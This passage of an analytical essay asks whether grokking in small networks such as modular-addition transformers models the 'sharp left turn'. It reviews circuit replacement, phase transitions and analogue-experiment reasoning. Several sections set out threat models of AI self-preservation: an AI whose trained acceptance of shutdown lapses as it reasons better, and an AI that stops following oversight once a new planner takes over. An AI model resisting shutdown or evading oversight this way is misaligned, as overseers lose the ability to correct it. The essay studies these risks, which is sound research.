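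With f = 1 and s = 0.05, for example, the flip comes at about t = 13.9, and all the answers change within about 0.00001 units of time. Amir's measure of squared error falls smoothly, from about 4.7 at the start to about 1.17 at the flip, and drops by only about 0.000001 while accuracy goes from 0 to 100%. The training loss can be low long before the flip if the slow weight contributes little to it.

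Amir says this proves only that such cases exist, and does not claim that real networks are organized this way. But it means a late, sudden jump in accuracy is not enough to show that one circuit has replaced another. For modular addition, the evidence of replacement comes from the excluded loss and the other internal measurements, which have no counterpart in Amir's model.

### Is grokking a phase transition?

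Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, which suggests a real discontinuity, as when water boils. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a steep curve doesn't justify the term. A phase transition in physics gets sharper as the system gets larger, and physicists track it with an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one phase and large in the other. If only test accuracy changes, the transition may be a property of the test.

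*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for these signs in modular addition. The study used the modulus as the size of the system and trained the same kind of transformer for 13 prime moduli and ten shares of the addition table, with 50 random starts for each combination. Its order parameter compares the variation in the network's internal representations along their five main directions with the variation along all the others. It is high when the representations are concentrated in a few directions, as they should be after grokking.

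As the modulus grew, the change from spread-out to concentrated representations became sharper but stayed near the same share of the table, about 39%, or 42% in a finer follow-up with primes up to 397. The differences between runs near this boundary kept growing with the modulus, as they would at a true transition. In the follow-up, a curve that keeps growing fitted these differences better than a simple curve that levels off, by 16.8 points on AIC, a standard score for comparing statistical models. Bi and colleagues couldn't determine whether the transition is continuous or, like boiling, a jump between two distinct states.

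Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, mathematically derive a jump of the second kind. In their theory, a neuron is either insensitive to the rule the network has to learn or clearly tuned to it, with nothing in between. As the amount of data increases, tuned and insensitive neurons at first coexist, like droplets and vapour, and eventually all of them are tuned.

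These results are good evidence that the end state of a network depends sharply on how much data it has. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly a single network changes during training, because Bi and colleagues compared separate networks late in training, and Rubin and colleagues studied networks that had trained until they settled. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) follows networks through training and measures how the largest bursts of activity in the training updates grow with network size. The exponent for this growth changes continuously from about 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 after. So there can be two distinct end states even if a network moves slowly from one to the other, and these results don't contradict the gradual circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues measured.

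### Replacing a circuit or extending one

A more serious challenge to the idea of replacement comes from He and colleagues, whose networks answered two-step questions such as where Marie's husband was born. Early in training, the grokking network formed its reasoning path for ordinary facts, which retrieves the intermediate answer, Pierre, in the middle layers. Its performance on the reserved facts improved late in training, and it came to answer questions about them by the same path.

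The network that practised with those facts and skipped the long grokking phase also followed this path. He and colleagues therefore conclude that grokking is the gradual integration of memorized facts into an existing path, not the sudden acquisition of a new way of reasoning.

This doesn't refute the evidence from modular addition, where the excluded loss shows that the network changes how it produces the training answers. The evidence from two-step questions is also less precise. Finding Pierre in the middle layers of two networks shows that both retrieve him on the way to the answer, but they could do so with quite different weights. Still, the two tasks plausibly differ. A network learning modular addition first stores sums and later computes them, while a network learning two-step questions seems to find a reasoning path early and then slowly extend it to more facts. The accuracy curve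 looks much the same in both cases and in the runs that He and colleagues call fake grokking, where the expected path never forms.

### Does this happen in large models?

Unlike the networks in most grokking experiments, language models see most of their training text about once and learn many skills together. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that grokking matters much in practice. They argue that it mostly occurs with small algorithmic datasets, that it weakens as the dataset grows, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. When researchers did produce it with other kinds of data, they had to start the network with unusually large weights. They add that the curves often look striking because they show accuracy, and that loss curves are less remarkable. They still see grokking as a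 useful test for broader theories of how networks learn.

Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect less dramatic curves in large models. Their explanation of the sharp jump assumes two clusters of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, with nothing in between. But language modelling needs many families of circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and learning speed.

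In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report grokking in a practical language model. They examined ten snapshots from the training of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, known as experts. They describe local grokking, in which the loss on one group of training texts levels off and accuracy on similar benchmark questions rises later. This happened at different times for different groups, and they found no moment when the whole model grokked. After the loss levelled off, the model also sent different texts through increasingly similar sequences of experts. Li and colleagues interpret this as a move from memorizing individual texts to sharing computations between them.

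I don't find this very convincing as evidence of grokking. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so accuracy in each group was bound to rise around that time. They also count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stable, which can happen before the model has trained on it. They acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* raises the further problem that they fine-tuned each snapshot before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone. The change in routing is more interesting because it concerns the model's internals, but it doesn't identify a circuit that replaced another.

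*A Pre-Training Analogue* avoids some of these problems by using a simpler test on smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights. The models had to assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The researchers separated cases where the decisive phrase appeared word for word in the training text from cases where it did not. For five grammatical phenomena, accuracy reached 80% earlier on the phrases that had appeared, and random splits of the same size rarely produced as large a lag. The researchers excluded a sixth phenomenon that showed no lag. This is evidence of delayed generalization in language models, but on a modest scale, since the analysis covers only 2,000 training steps. It also doesn't establish whether the models first stored phrases and then switched to a rule, or just learned the rule more quickly for familiar phrases.

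There is more direct evidence that mechanisms in language models change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looks at texts that mention Mary and John and then continue "John gave a drink to". The next word should be Mary, but at one early stage of training the model scores John, the repeated name, higher. At that stage, replacing the model's internal state at the second mention of John with a random one raised Mary's score relative to John's by 0.92, enough to make Mary the preferred answer. In the fully trained model, the same intervention lowered it by 4.13 and made John the preferred answer. The state at that position therefore first supports the wrong answer and later supports the right one. However, the model's answer changes too, whereas a grokking network answers its training questions correctly both before and after one mechanism replaces another.

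Induction heads, the circuits that help a model continue repeated sequences, are the best example of an abrupt change. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer went through the change after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training. The models' measured ability to learn from earlier text rose from less than 0.15 nats (units of prediction loss) to about 0.4. This measure is continuous, so right-or-wrong scoring can't have created the jump. Kendiukhov also reports a wider dispute about sudden abilities in larger models. Some researchers attribute them to the choice of metric, while others found that the jumps persist with continuous metrics.

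But induction heads seem to add an ability that the model lacked, with no sign that they replace a circuit that already gave the right answers. Varma and colleagues mention another group's experiment in which answers stored in the weights eventually replaced induction heads when there was no weight decay. With weight decay, the induction heads remained strong. The efficiency theory would predict this if induction heads are the more efficient solution.

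### Many small jumps

Nanda and Lieberum speculated in 2022 that abrupt changes could also be common in large models without showing up in the overall loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each either learned or not. Some quanta are useful much more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

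Suppose the k-th most useful piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and each piece reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. After the network has learned n pieces, the loss above the minimum is roughly proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.4, doubling the number of pieces reduces this excess loss by about 24%. Each new piece produces a sudden gain on the few predictions that need it but hardly changes the average loss, so the overall curve looks smooth.

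Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether a particular set of three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

The results for real language models were less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues compared models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The loss fell abruptly at one model size for some words in the test text, but for most words it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predictions for most words depend on several pieces of knowledge, but a single mechanism that improves gradually could produce the same pattern. Their theoretical model also describes how new pieces are learned and doesn't require any of them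 to replace an older one.

The smooth loss curves of large models are therefore equally compatible with many sudden replacements and with none. To tell which is happening, researchers would need something like excluded loss for a large model. Nanda and colleagues could define excluded loss only because they had already worked out, with much manual effort, how one small network adds.

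## The argument that narrow scope makes grokking a poor model

Researchers can't yet tell whether large models replace circuits in sudden jumps, so using grokking as a guide to the sharp left turn is an argument by analogy. An obvious objection is that grokking involves one task while the sharp left turn involves many. Since all analogies compare things that differ in some way, this objection needs a reason why the difference in scope matters.

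### When a difference matters

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar system, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sorts their features into three groups, using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy covers the known similarities, the negative analogy covers the known differences, and the neutral analogy covers features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

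Grokking has few known similarities to the sharp left turn it is meant to model, partly because nobody has observed a sharp left turn. In both cases a system gets better at something its training examples didn't include, and in some versions of the threat it does so suddenly. The differences include the number of tasks, the size of the network and the thousands of passes a grokking network makes through the same data. We don't know whether a sharp left turn would involve one circuit replacing another.

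Counting similarities is a bad way to judge an analogy. Microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which suggests that Mars could support life too. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the extra similarity is the cold, which weakens the argument because freezing temperatures work against life.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter requirements for analogies in the 1960s. The two systems must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the target must have every essential property of the source. By this standard, physicists had to stop comparing heat to a flowing fluid once they discovered that heat is not conserved, since conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

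But what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. The analogy is a good one, even though rectangles and boxes differ in something as basic as their number of dimensions.

The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore starts from the argument someone wants to make. He first requires a clear connection, within the source, between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. For rectangles, this is the proof that the square is best. He also requires some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. For boxes, this means checking whether the proof relies on anything that is missing in three dimensions.

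Modular addition meets the first condition unusually well, because researchers have traced the jump in accuracy to the growth of one circuit and the removal of another. The second condition is the problem, because narrow scope is a critical difference if what happens inside a grokking network depends on its having only one thing to learn.

### Laboratory black holes

Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off faint heat radiation. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, explains that nobody can expect to detect this radiation directly, because for a black hole as heavy as the Sun, its temperature would be about a hundred million times lower than that of the background radiation that fills the universe.

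In 1981 the physicist William Unruh pointed out that a fluid flowing faster than sound traps sound waves much as a black hole traps light. The equations have the same form and predict that the fluid should emit faint sound. Jeff Steinhauer reported observing this effect in 2016 in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum object.

Such experiments are controversial as evidence about real black holes. Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that they could be evidence if physicists found the effect in several different kinds of system. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, showed that matching equations are not enough. Hawking's calculation involves wavelengths so short that the theories behind it should no longer apply, and the fluid calculation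 has a similar problem at the scale of atoms. The experiments are evidence about black holes only if there is an independent reason to think that the physics of very short wavelengths makes little difference to either effect.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that short wavelengths make little difference in both systems. Black holes radiate with probability 90% if this shared assumption is true and 30% if it is false, which gives 60% overall. A successful fluid experiment might raise the probability of the assumption to 70%, which would raise the probability that black holes radiate to 72%. More experiments could never push it above 90%, the probability if the assumption were certain. If nothing connected the two systems, it would stay at 60% however many fluid experiments succeeded.

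Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) reply in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* that the argument begs the question. To apply the laboratory result to black holes, physicists must first assume that Hawking's model describes black holes, which is what they wanted to find out.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) argue in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* that this objection would rule out too much, including Galileo's inference from shadows that the Moon has mountains, which he made without first confirming that light travels in straight lines there. They think the experiments can modestly raise confidence in Hawking's prediction because physicists can recognize important similarities between the two systems, such as a stable horizon, without relying on Hawking's model.

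Nappo and Cangiotti note that biologists can generalize from model organisms largely because of common ancestry. Grokking networks and large language models have a similar connection, since both are usually transformers and learn by the same kind of small adjustments to their weights. It is therefore plausible that they share mechanisms.

The comparison between grokking and the sharp left turn is also weaker than the one between fluids and gravity, because nobody has equations for the sharp left turn that those of grokking could match. Unruh defended the fluid experiments by saying that although something might make gravity behave differently, it is "hard to imagine what that something could be". It is easy to imagine how the sharp left turn might differ from grokking, because a large model learns many skills at once, and they might not all improve suddenly at the same time.

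### The argument

The complaint about narrow scope can now take a more exact form:

1. A small system informs us about the capability side of the sharp left turn only if it reproduces the feature that gives the threat its force.
2. That feature is competence in untrained domains.
3. A grokked network gains no competence in untrained domains.
4. Therefore, a grokked network does not inform us about the capability side.

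The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Must a model reproduce the dangerous feature?

The requirement in premise 1 is too strong, because scientists often model part of a thing and leave out whatever makes the whole important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, the target of a model can be "a selected part of the world". Dardashti and colleagues mention experiments on how well the iron in planetary cores conducts heat. Researchers squeezed small samples of iron between diamonds and heated them with lasers, matching the pressures and temperatures inside planets between the sizes of Mercury and Earth. The samples have no magnetic field like a planet's, but they can still conduct heat as well as the iron in a planet's core does.

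Grokking may model one part of sudden capability gain. A network that only does modular addition might show how abruptly an ability can appear, even if it doesn't show how far abilities extend.

This defence assumes that the part behaves the same way outside the whole. That is reasonable for iron, whose conductivity at a given pressure and temperature doesn't depend on how much of it there is. But how abruptly a model improves may well depend on how much it is learning. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment with 500 subtasks, the average loss fell smoothly because the sudden drops on individual subtasks came at different times. If they had all come at once, the average would have dropped suddenly too. An experiment with a single task can't show whether the drops in a large model would coincide or be spread out.

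A more defensible version of the premise is that a small system is evidence about a question only if it reproduces the features that matter for that question. Grokking could then still be evidence about how abruptly a single ability can appear, but not about whether abilities will extend to new domains or whether abilities in different domains will rise together. It is at most partial evidence about how abrupt a broad gain would be, because that also depends on how the separate abilities are related.

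### Is breadth what makes the threat serious?

Suddenness and breadth can occur separately, as these cases illustrate:

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | Chess programs, which took about four decades to progress from weak play to beating the world champion | An imagined AI that masters forty new fields, one after another, over ten years |
| **Sudden** | A small network that groks modular addition | The sharp left turn, and, if Soares is right, the rise of humans |

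Both of the broad AIs could threaten the world, but neither of the narrow systems could, however quickly it improved. This supports premise 2 and fits Soares's emphasis on mastery of the fields that let humans, unlike chimpanzees, reshape the world. It also fits the four researchers' division of the threat, in which far-reaching generalization is essential and a sudden transition is optional.

Suddenness still matters because it affects whether anyone could respond. Soares says he often hears the objection that before a small team has an AI that could kill everyone, a larger body such as a government will have a slightly weaker one and use it to keep any single AI from taking over. He answers that human abilities rose sharply above those of other animals, so a slightly weaker rival may not exist at the time. If broad gains came gradually, this answer would fail and the objection would be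 much stronger.

He also imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions and lets designated characters remove it from a game, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities extend far beyond the games, and the training that made it accept removal stops working. If its abilities extended gradually, OpenMind could notice the failure in a slightly unfamiliar setting first.

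Premise 2 is therefore right about what makes the system powerful, but it leaves out part of what makes the threat hard to manage. We might learn about that part from grokking. But the two sudden cases in the table are sudden on different timescales. The rise of humans was fast for evolution, and grokking is fast for a training run. How manageable the threat is depends on whether people have time to notice and act, and we can't convert a number of epochs in a small network into weeks or months of warning about a large one.

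There is also no undisputed case of a gain that was both sudden and broad. If there were, researchers could check whether its causes resemble those of grokking.

### Is the addition table a whole world?

One could object to premise 3 that scope is relative. A network that adds modulo 113 can encounter only 12,769 pairs of numbers. It gets about 30% of them right before it groks and nearly all of them right afterwards. If an AI went from competence in 30% of human subjects to competence in all of them, people would call it a broad gain.

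But the two cases aren't parallel, because the training pairs are scattered at random over the whole table. The equivalent for human subjects would be an AI that trained on 30% of the questions in every subject and then learned to answer the rest. That would be useful, but its developers would have trained it in every subject, so the worry about untrained domains wouldn't arise.

Dividing the table more finely doesn't make grokking a gain across many tasks. If "add 0" through "add 112" count as 113 separate tasks, each has about 34 examples in the training set, so none of them is untrained. If every pair counts as its own domain, then working out 100 + 50 is as much of a step into a new domain as going from arithmetic to bioengineering, and the word "domain" no longer distinguishes anything. The network fills in gaps throughout a task it was already learning, without adding new tasks to its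 range.

Premise 3 needs a small qualification because, in the transfer experiments, grokking one operation sometimes helped a network learn a related one. The premise still holds if it means that grokking alone does not make the network competent in untrained domains.

The network's failure to do anything else is not evidence against a sharp left turn, though. Its input has room for only two numbers and an equals sign, so it can't be tested on other subjects, such as chemistry. It is therefore no more a precedent for narrow gains in large models than for broad ones.

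### A network with thirty operations

A small network could, in principle, show the sudden gain across many tasks that ordinary grokking lacks. For example, a transformer could receive two numbers modulo 113 and a symbol for one of thirty operations, such as addition, subtraction or multiplication. It would train on 30% of each operation's table, memorizing all its training examples and failing on everything else. It would then grok addition, and what it had learned would let it master the other twenty-nine operations within a few hundred steps.

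This network would be about as small as the usual ones and would still only do arithmetic, but it would be a much better model of the sharp left turn. The weakness of grokking as a model is therefore that success on one task doesn't bring success on others, not that the networks are tiny or the tasks artificial.

Some of the thirty operations might follow addition fairly easily. Subtraction can use the same circles as addition, because subtracting a number means rotating the other way. Multiplication needs the numbers in a different order, which a network that had arranged them for addition would still have to learn. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. If the numbers are placed around a circle in that order, with positions counted from 0, multiplying two of them becomes adding their positions. The number 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position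 3, so their product is at position 5, which holds 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

For all thirty operations to emerge together, they would probably have to depend on the same missing piece. Perhaps the network has already formed a circuit for each operation but lacks the part that uses the operation symbol to select the right circuit. Completing that part would make all the circuits useful at once. The four researchers proposed this kind of bottleneck to explain sudden transitions. In that case, though, addition would only be the first operation to benefit, and wouldn't have caused the others to improve.

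To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could retrain the network from the same starting weights but replace the addition table with random answers, so that it had just as much to memorize but no addition rule to find. If accuracy on the other twenty-nine operations still jumped at the same time, learning addition hadn't caused the improvement. If accuracy stayed at chance or improved much later, it probably had.

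Even a positive result would not show competence in an untrained domain, because all thirty tables were in the training data. It would support the two optional claims, that abilities rise together and that they rise suddenly, but not the essential one. To test the essential claim, the researchers would need a thirty-first operation that never appeared in training and that the network had to infer from worked examples in its input. They would measure accuracy on this operation just before and just after the jump. If it jumped too, the gain would have extended to a new rule, but not to a new subject.

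Some experiments have gone beyond a single task. One network grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication together, and others learned to infer unfamiliar linear functions from examples. But researchers did not show in either case that mastering one operation caused the network to master the rest.

### What survives if a premise fails

The weaker version of premise 1 and the other two premises still support the conclusion that grokking is not evidence for or against the claim that an AI's abilities will extend to domains outside its training. People who expect an AI to master bioengineering without being taught it need other grounds, such as Soares's argument about the common structure of good reasoning.

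Contrary to the original conclusion, grokking could be evidence about the capability side. If suddenness is part of what makes the threat hard to manage, grokking could be evidence about that suddenness, provided there is an independent reason to expect similar dynamics in a broad gain. More examples of ordinary grokking won't provide that reason. Researchers have already produced it with permutations, images and text, but each time on a single task, so these results don't test the effect of breadth. Nappo and Cangiotti similarly criticize accumulating fluid experiments, arguing that generalizing from many instances is especially weak when the target is known to differ from all of them.

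Even the strongest form of the argument would fail if premise 3 were false. A network that passed the test with the thirty-first operation would come close to showing that premise 3 is false. How close depends on whether a new arithmetic rule counts as a new domain.

One way to test how strongly an analogy supports a claim is to ask what people would conclude if the comparison came out the other way. *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) argues that if a fluid experiment contradicted Hawking's prediction, physicists should reject the analogy and conclude that they don't understand real black holes well enough. Similarly, if new measurements showed that grokking is always gradual, people who expect a sharp left turn would have little reason to change their minds, since their main evidence is human evolution. Sudden grokking therefore shouldn't make them much more confident.

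An analogy that provides little evidence can still suggest what to look for. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) argues that laboratory analogues can be useful in this way without confirming anything. But an analogy can also suggest the wrong thing to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, and spent years searching the spectra for patterns like musical harmonics. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation. Developers guided by grokking might similarly watch for one dramatic jump in a single curve and miss a broad gain made up of many small ones.

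## The argument that circuit replacement is the relevant feature

The objection from narrow scope holds only if a model of the sharp left turn has to show a gain in breadth. Some people who worry about the threat are more interested in what happens inside the system. A reviewer on LessWrong complained that readers of Soares's post had missed its account of the specific dynamics that break alignment. In the reviewer's own sketch of them, a different kind of solution takes over inside the network, in a switch that might be "akin to grokking". If the danger comes from that switch, it hardly matters that a grokking network can only do addition.

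The argument goes like this:

1. The sharp left turn is dangerous because a new mechanism comes to produce the AI's behaviour, so the assurances that developers gained about the old mechanism lapse.
2. In grokking, a network's answers on its training data stay the same while the mechanism behind them changes.
3. This kind of change does not depend on how many domains the new mechanism serves.
4. Therefore, grokking models the relevant feature of the sharp left turn.

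An assurance is something developers have established about a system and continue to rely on. Suppose someone audits the modular addition network at epoch 1,400, when it has just memorized its 3,831 training pairs. They delete the five key frequencies from its computation, find that performance on the training pairs hardly drops, and report that these frequencies are unimportant. After training ends, the same deletion reduces performance to chance. The intact network gives the same 3,831 answers at both times, so checking only those answers would not reveal that the report was out of date.

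An audit of a real AI might show something more important, such as that the AI doesn't plan ahead when it answers a certain kind of question.

### Incentives without a new mechanism

Soares explains the danger differently. An AI will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, by staying in operation, so a capable system has an incentive to avoid shutdown. Developers can train it to accept shutdown anyway, but this only gives it a habit that conflicts with the incentive. Soares expects the system to drop the habit once it reasons well enough, just as a mistake in arithmetic disappears once a system learns to do arithmetic correctly.

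An assurance about an AI's behavior could fail without any new mechanism. An AI might always plan by the same search procedure, but look three steps ahead early in training and thirty steps ahead later. If it discovers only with the longer search that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, the assurance that it accepts shutdown fails although nothing inside it has been replaced. The four researchers who divided the threat into claims also say that alignment techniques can fail either because a capability comes from something new or because the same mechanism has reached a much higher level.

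A new mechanism can also be harmless. If a manufacturer replaced a calculator's lookup table with a circuit that computes the answers, customers would be no worse off.

Even Soares's central analogy, human evolution, looks more like an addition than a replacement. Natural selection favoured apes that left more offspring, but the apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these drives rather than making reproduction their goal, and used their new abilities to satisfy them, for example by inventing condoms. If an AI followed this pattern, its old motives would survive and only the means of satisfying them would change. Grokking on modular addition is a poor model of this because the old circuit disappears.

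The best reply is that incentives have to come from some mechanism. The LessWrong reviewer imagines a network that begins as a fuzzy collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goals. A coherent agent, one that pursues its goals consistently, would perform better, so training pushes the network toward becoming one. But the agent would store its goals in a different way, so the heuristics' goals would have no influence on the agent's goals. On this account, alignment is lost because the agent replaces the heuristics, and the incentives Soares describes explain what the agent does afterwards.

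The reviewer offers the grokking-like switch only as a possibility, though. They also describe a route in which the more capable and goal-directed parts of the collection gradually gain influence. They say they haven't worked on the problem and don't understand it well.

Premise 1 is therefore too strong. A weaker version, that replacement is one way assurances can lapse, is plausible and fits Soares's account. He expects AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, which he thinks will give developers a false sense of security. But with the weaker premise, grokking models only one possible route to the danger, and only the part of that route that comes before any incentives.

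### From rules of thumb to a general method

Premise 2 is true of modular addition, where researchers have measured the change. It is doubtful for two-step questions, where He, Zhang and colleagues found the same reasoning path in networks that had grokked and networks that hadn't.

Even in modular addition, the old mechanism is a lookup table, which is very different from the rules of thumb in the threat. The table gives no useful answer for most of the pairs it hasn't stored, so it isn't an early, weak form of general competence. Rules of thumb work fairly well in new situations. For example, the advice to develop your pieces early in chess helps in games that nobody has played before. Developers might reasonably trust an AI that runs on such rules, because it keeps passing new tests. Nobody has a reason to trust a lookup table beyond its entries, so replacing it doesn't undermine any justified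 trust.

The generalizing circuit in an addition network displaces the memorizing one because it gets the same answers with smaller weights, whereas the reviewer's coherent agent takes over because it performs better. In the agent's case, scores on the training tasks should improve during the switch, which would give developers a visible sign of it.

One can reply that this is a problem with the standard experiment, and that other small networks do go from a weak general method to a stronger one. For example, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten symbols and its own table of probabilities, so 7 might usually follow 4 in one chain but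 rarely in another. The network has to predict each next symbol in a sequence without being told which chain produced it.

Early in training, the networks counted how often each symbol had occurred. This counts as a rule of thumb here because it works on any chain, even one absent from training. It works badly, though, because it ignores the current symbol. Networks trained on enough different chains then switched abruptly to a much better method. If the current symbol is 4, they look up what followed the earlier 4s in the sequence. If 7 followed twelve of the twenty earlier 4s, they give 7 a probability of about 60%. The circuit that does this is a kind of induction head.

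Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by disabling the connections between the network's parts one at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. They explain that the switch is abrupt because the new method depends on two layers. One records which symbol came before each position, and the other searches those records for a match. Neither is much use without the other, so the loss falls steeply only once both are strong enough to work together.

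In the Markov chain experiment, the old mechanism is a rule of thumb, so the switch looks much more like heuristics giving way to a general learner than grokking does. But the network's predictions on the training chains also improve at the switch, so it isn't an example of premise 2. In modular addition, the training answers do stay the same, but the old mechanism is a lookup table. The threat the reviewer describes is closer to the Markov chain experiment, which suggests that the constant training answers in grokking may not be a feature worth modelling.

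### Old circuits that stay

Premise 3 may fail because a replacement is complete only when a network has a single task. Once an addition network can compute every sum, its memorizing circuit is no longer useful, and weight decay can remove it. In a network that solves several kinds of problems, an old circuit may still be useful for some of them.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on lists of 200 facts such as *dp = p*. The letters stand for elements of a group, a set with an operation that shares certain properties with addition. Some groups used modular addition, and others consisted of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, square or pentagon. Each letter's meaning changed from list to list, so the network could only work it out from the facts it was given.

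The network first learned to copy an answer from an identical fact earlier in the list, and then from the same fact with the letters swapped. Later it learned to work out answers it couldn't copy, for example by eliminating impossible ones. But it kept the copying mechanism. Most of this mechanism is in a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions. In the rotation and reflection groups, the order of the letters matters, so copying from a swapped fact often gives the wrong answer. In those cases the head still favoured the answer it was reading 97% of the time, but the correct answer only 32.5% of the time.

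A network can also retain an old method alongside a new one and use either, depending on the input. He, Doshi and colleagues found that their four-layer network used the weaker method of rescaling a single example when it had only one or two examples. With about ten, it combined the examples. Both methods were present in the same weights, so a test with short inputs would have found only the weaker one. An assurance based on that test would fail on longer inputs, even without further training.

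A model learning several tasks, even closely related ones, can go through this change at a different time for each, and in no fixed order. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers on addition, multiplication and the sum of two squares, all modulo 97. In one run, the network grokked multiplication at step 17,900, the sum of squares at 24,800 and addition at 30,500. In another run that differed only in its random start, it grokked all three between steps 12,300 and 13,900. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) also reports two separate jumps, in a learning method that doesn't use a neural network, but there addition came before the sum of squares.

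The clearest evidence against premise 3 comes from Gibson and colleagues, who varied the number of Markov chains in the training data. A network can also do well on its training chains by memorizing their probability tables. It then uses the sequence to identify the chain and looks up the rest. Which method it ended up with depended on the number of chains:

| Chains in training | What the network learns after counting symbols | Prediction on unseen chains |
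|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorizes the chains | Never becomes good |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms the induction head, then memorizes the chains | Improves suddenly, then gets worse |
| More than about 7,000 | It forms the induction head and keeps it | Improves suddenly and stays good |

The upper limit is an estimate, because the researchers couldn't train networks indefinitely to see whether they would eventually memorize. Still, the number of tasks affects whether the general circuit forms, and whether it replaces another circuit or is replaced by one. These chains all belong to one family, so they are tasks rather than domains, but a much greater variety of tasks would probably also make a difference.

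A defender of premise 3 can reply that an assurance may stop being reliable without a complete replacement. Suppose a planner takes over an AI's decisions about its own oversight and leaves everything else to the old heuristics. The AI would write code exactly as before, but we could no longer rely on any assurance about how it responds to oversight. This reply is good, but it makes the danger depend on which situations the new mechanism controls, and we can't learn from a network with one task which situations it would control first.

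### What drives the change in a large model?

Another problem for premise 3 is that large models may lack the pressure behind grokking, which is weight decay over thousands of passes through the same data. In Xu's experiments with two operations, reducing weight decay to a tenth of its highest value delayed grokking from about step 13,000 to step 98,000. Without weight decay, the networks still had not grokked when Xu stopped training them, after at most 250,000 steps.

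Grokking can also occur without weight decay. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, produced it in a two-layer network trained with ordinary gradient descent and no regularization. The network still learned features suited to the structure of the task.

Limited storage could also favour general circuits. Gibson and colleagues suggest that beyond about 7,000 chains, their network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve individual chains, so it has to keep using the general method. A language model can't store all its training text either, so the same effect could occur even if it reads each passage only once.

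Which circuit wins also depends on how quickly each one is learned, so the winner is not always the one that would eventually predict best. Gibson and colleagues argue that the circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and so receives more of the training signal. To test this, they slowed the learning of one part of the induction head, and the network then needed about twice as many chains to form one. When they instead made memorizing easier by giving the network the identity of each chain, the number of chains needed rose about tenfold.

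So one circuit could replace another in a large model without scarce data or weight decay. But if the cause is different, the timing may be too, and nobody could use the long delay in grokking to estimate how long the replacement would take.

### An experiment with both features

The arguments about scope and replacement would be easier to settle with a network that shows both. The test with a thirty-first operation, which the network must infer from worked examples, measures only breadth. Researchers could test for replacement too by withholding many operations and checking whether accuracy on them changes when the network's circuits change.

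He, Doshi and colleagues used linear operations modulo 29, such as 2*x* + 5*y*. These would be a good choice because there are 841 of them.

The choice of withheld operations affects what the results can show. The networks that Power and colleagues trained never learned one particular cubic expression, so failure on that operation would reveal very little. A network that succeeds on multiplication may have learned less than it seems, because rearranging the numbers turns multiplication into addition.

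The training set would also have to contain few enough operations for the network to memorize their answers first, because otherwise there would be no memorizing circuit to replace.

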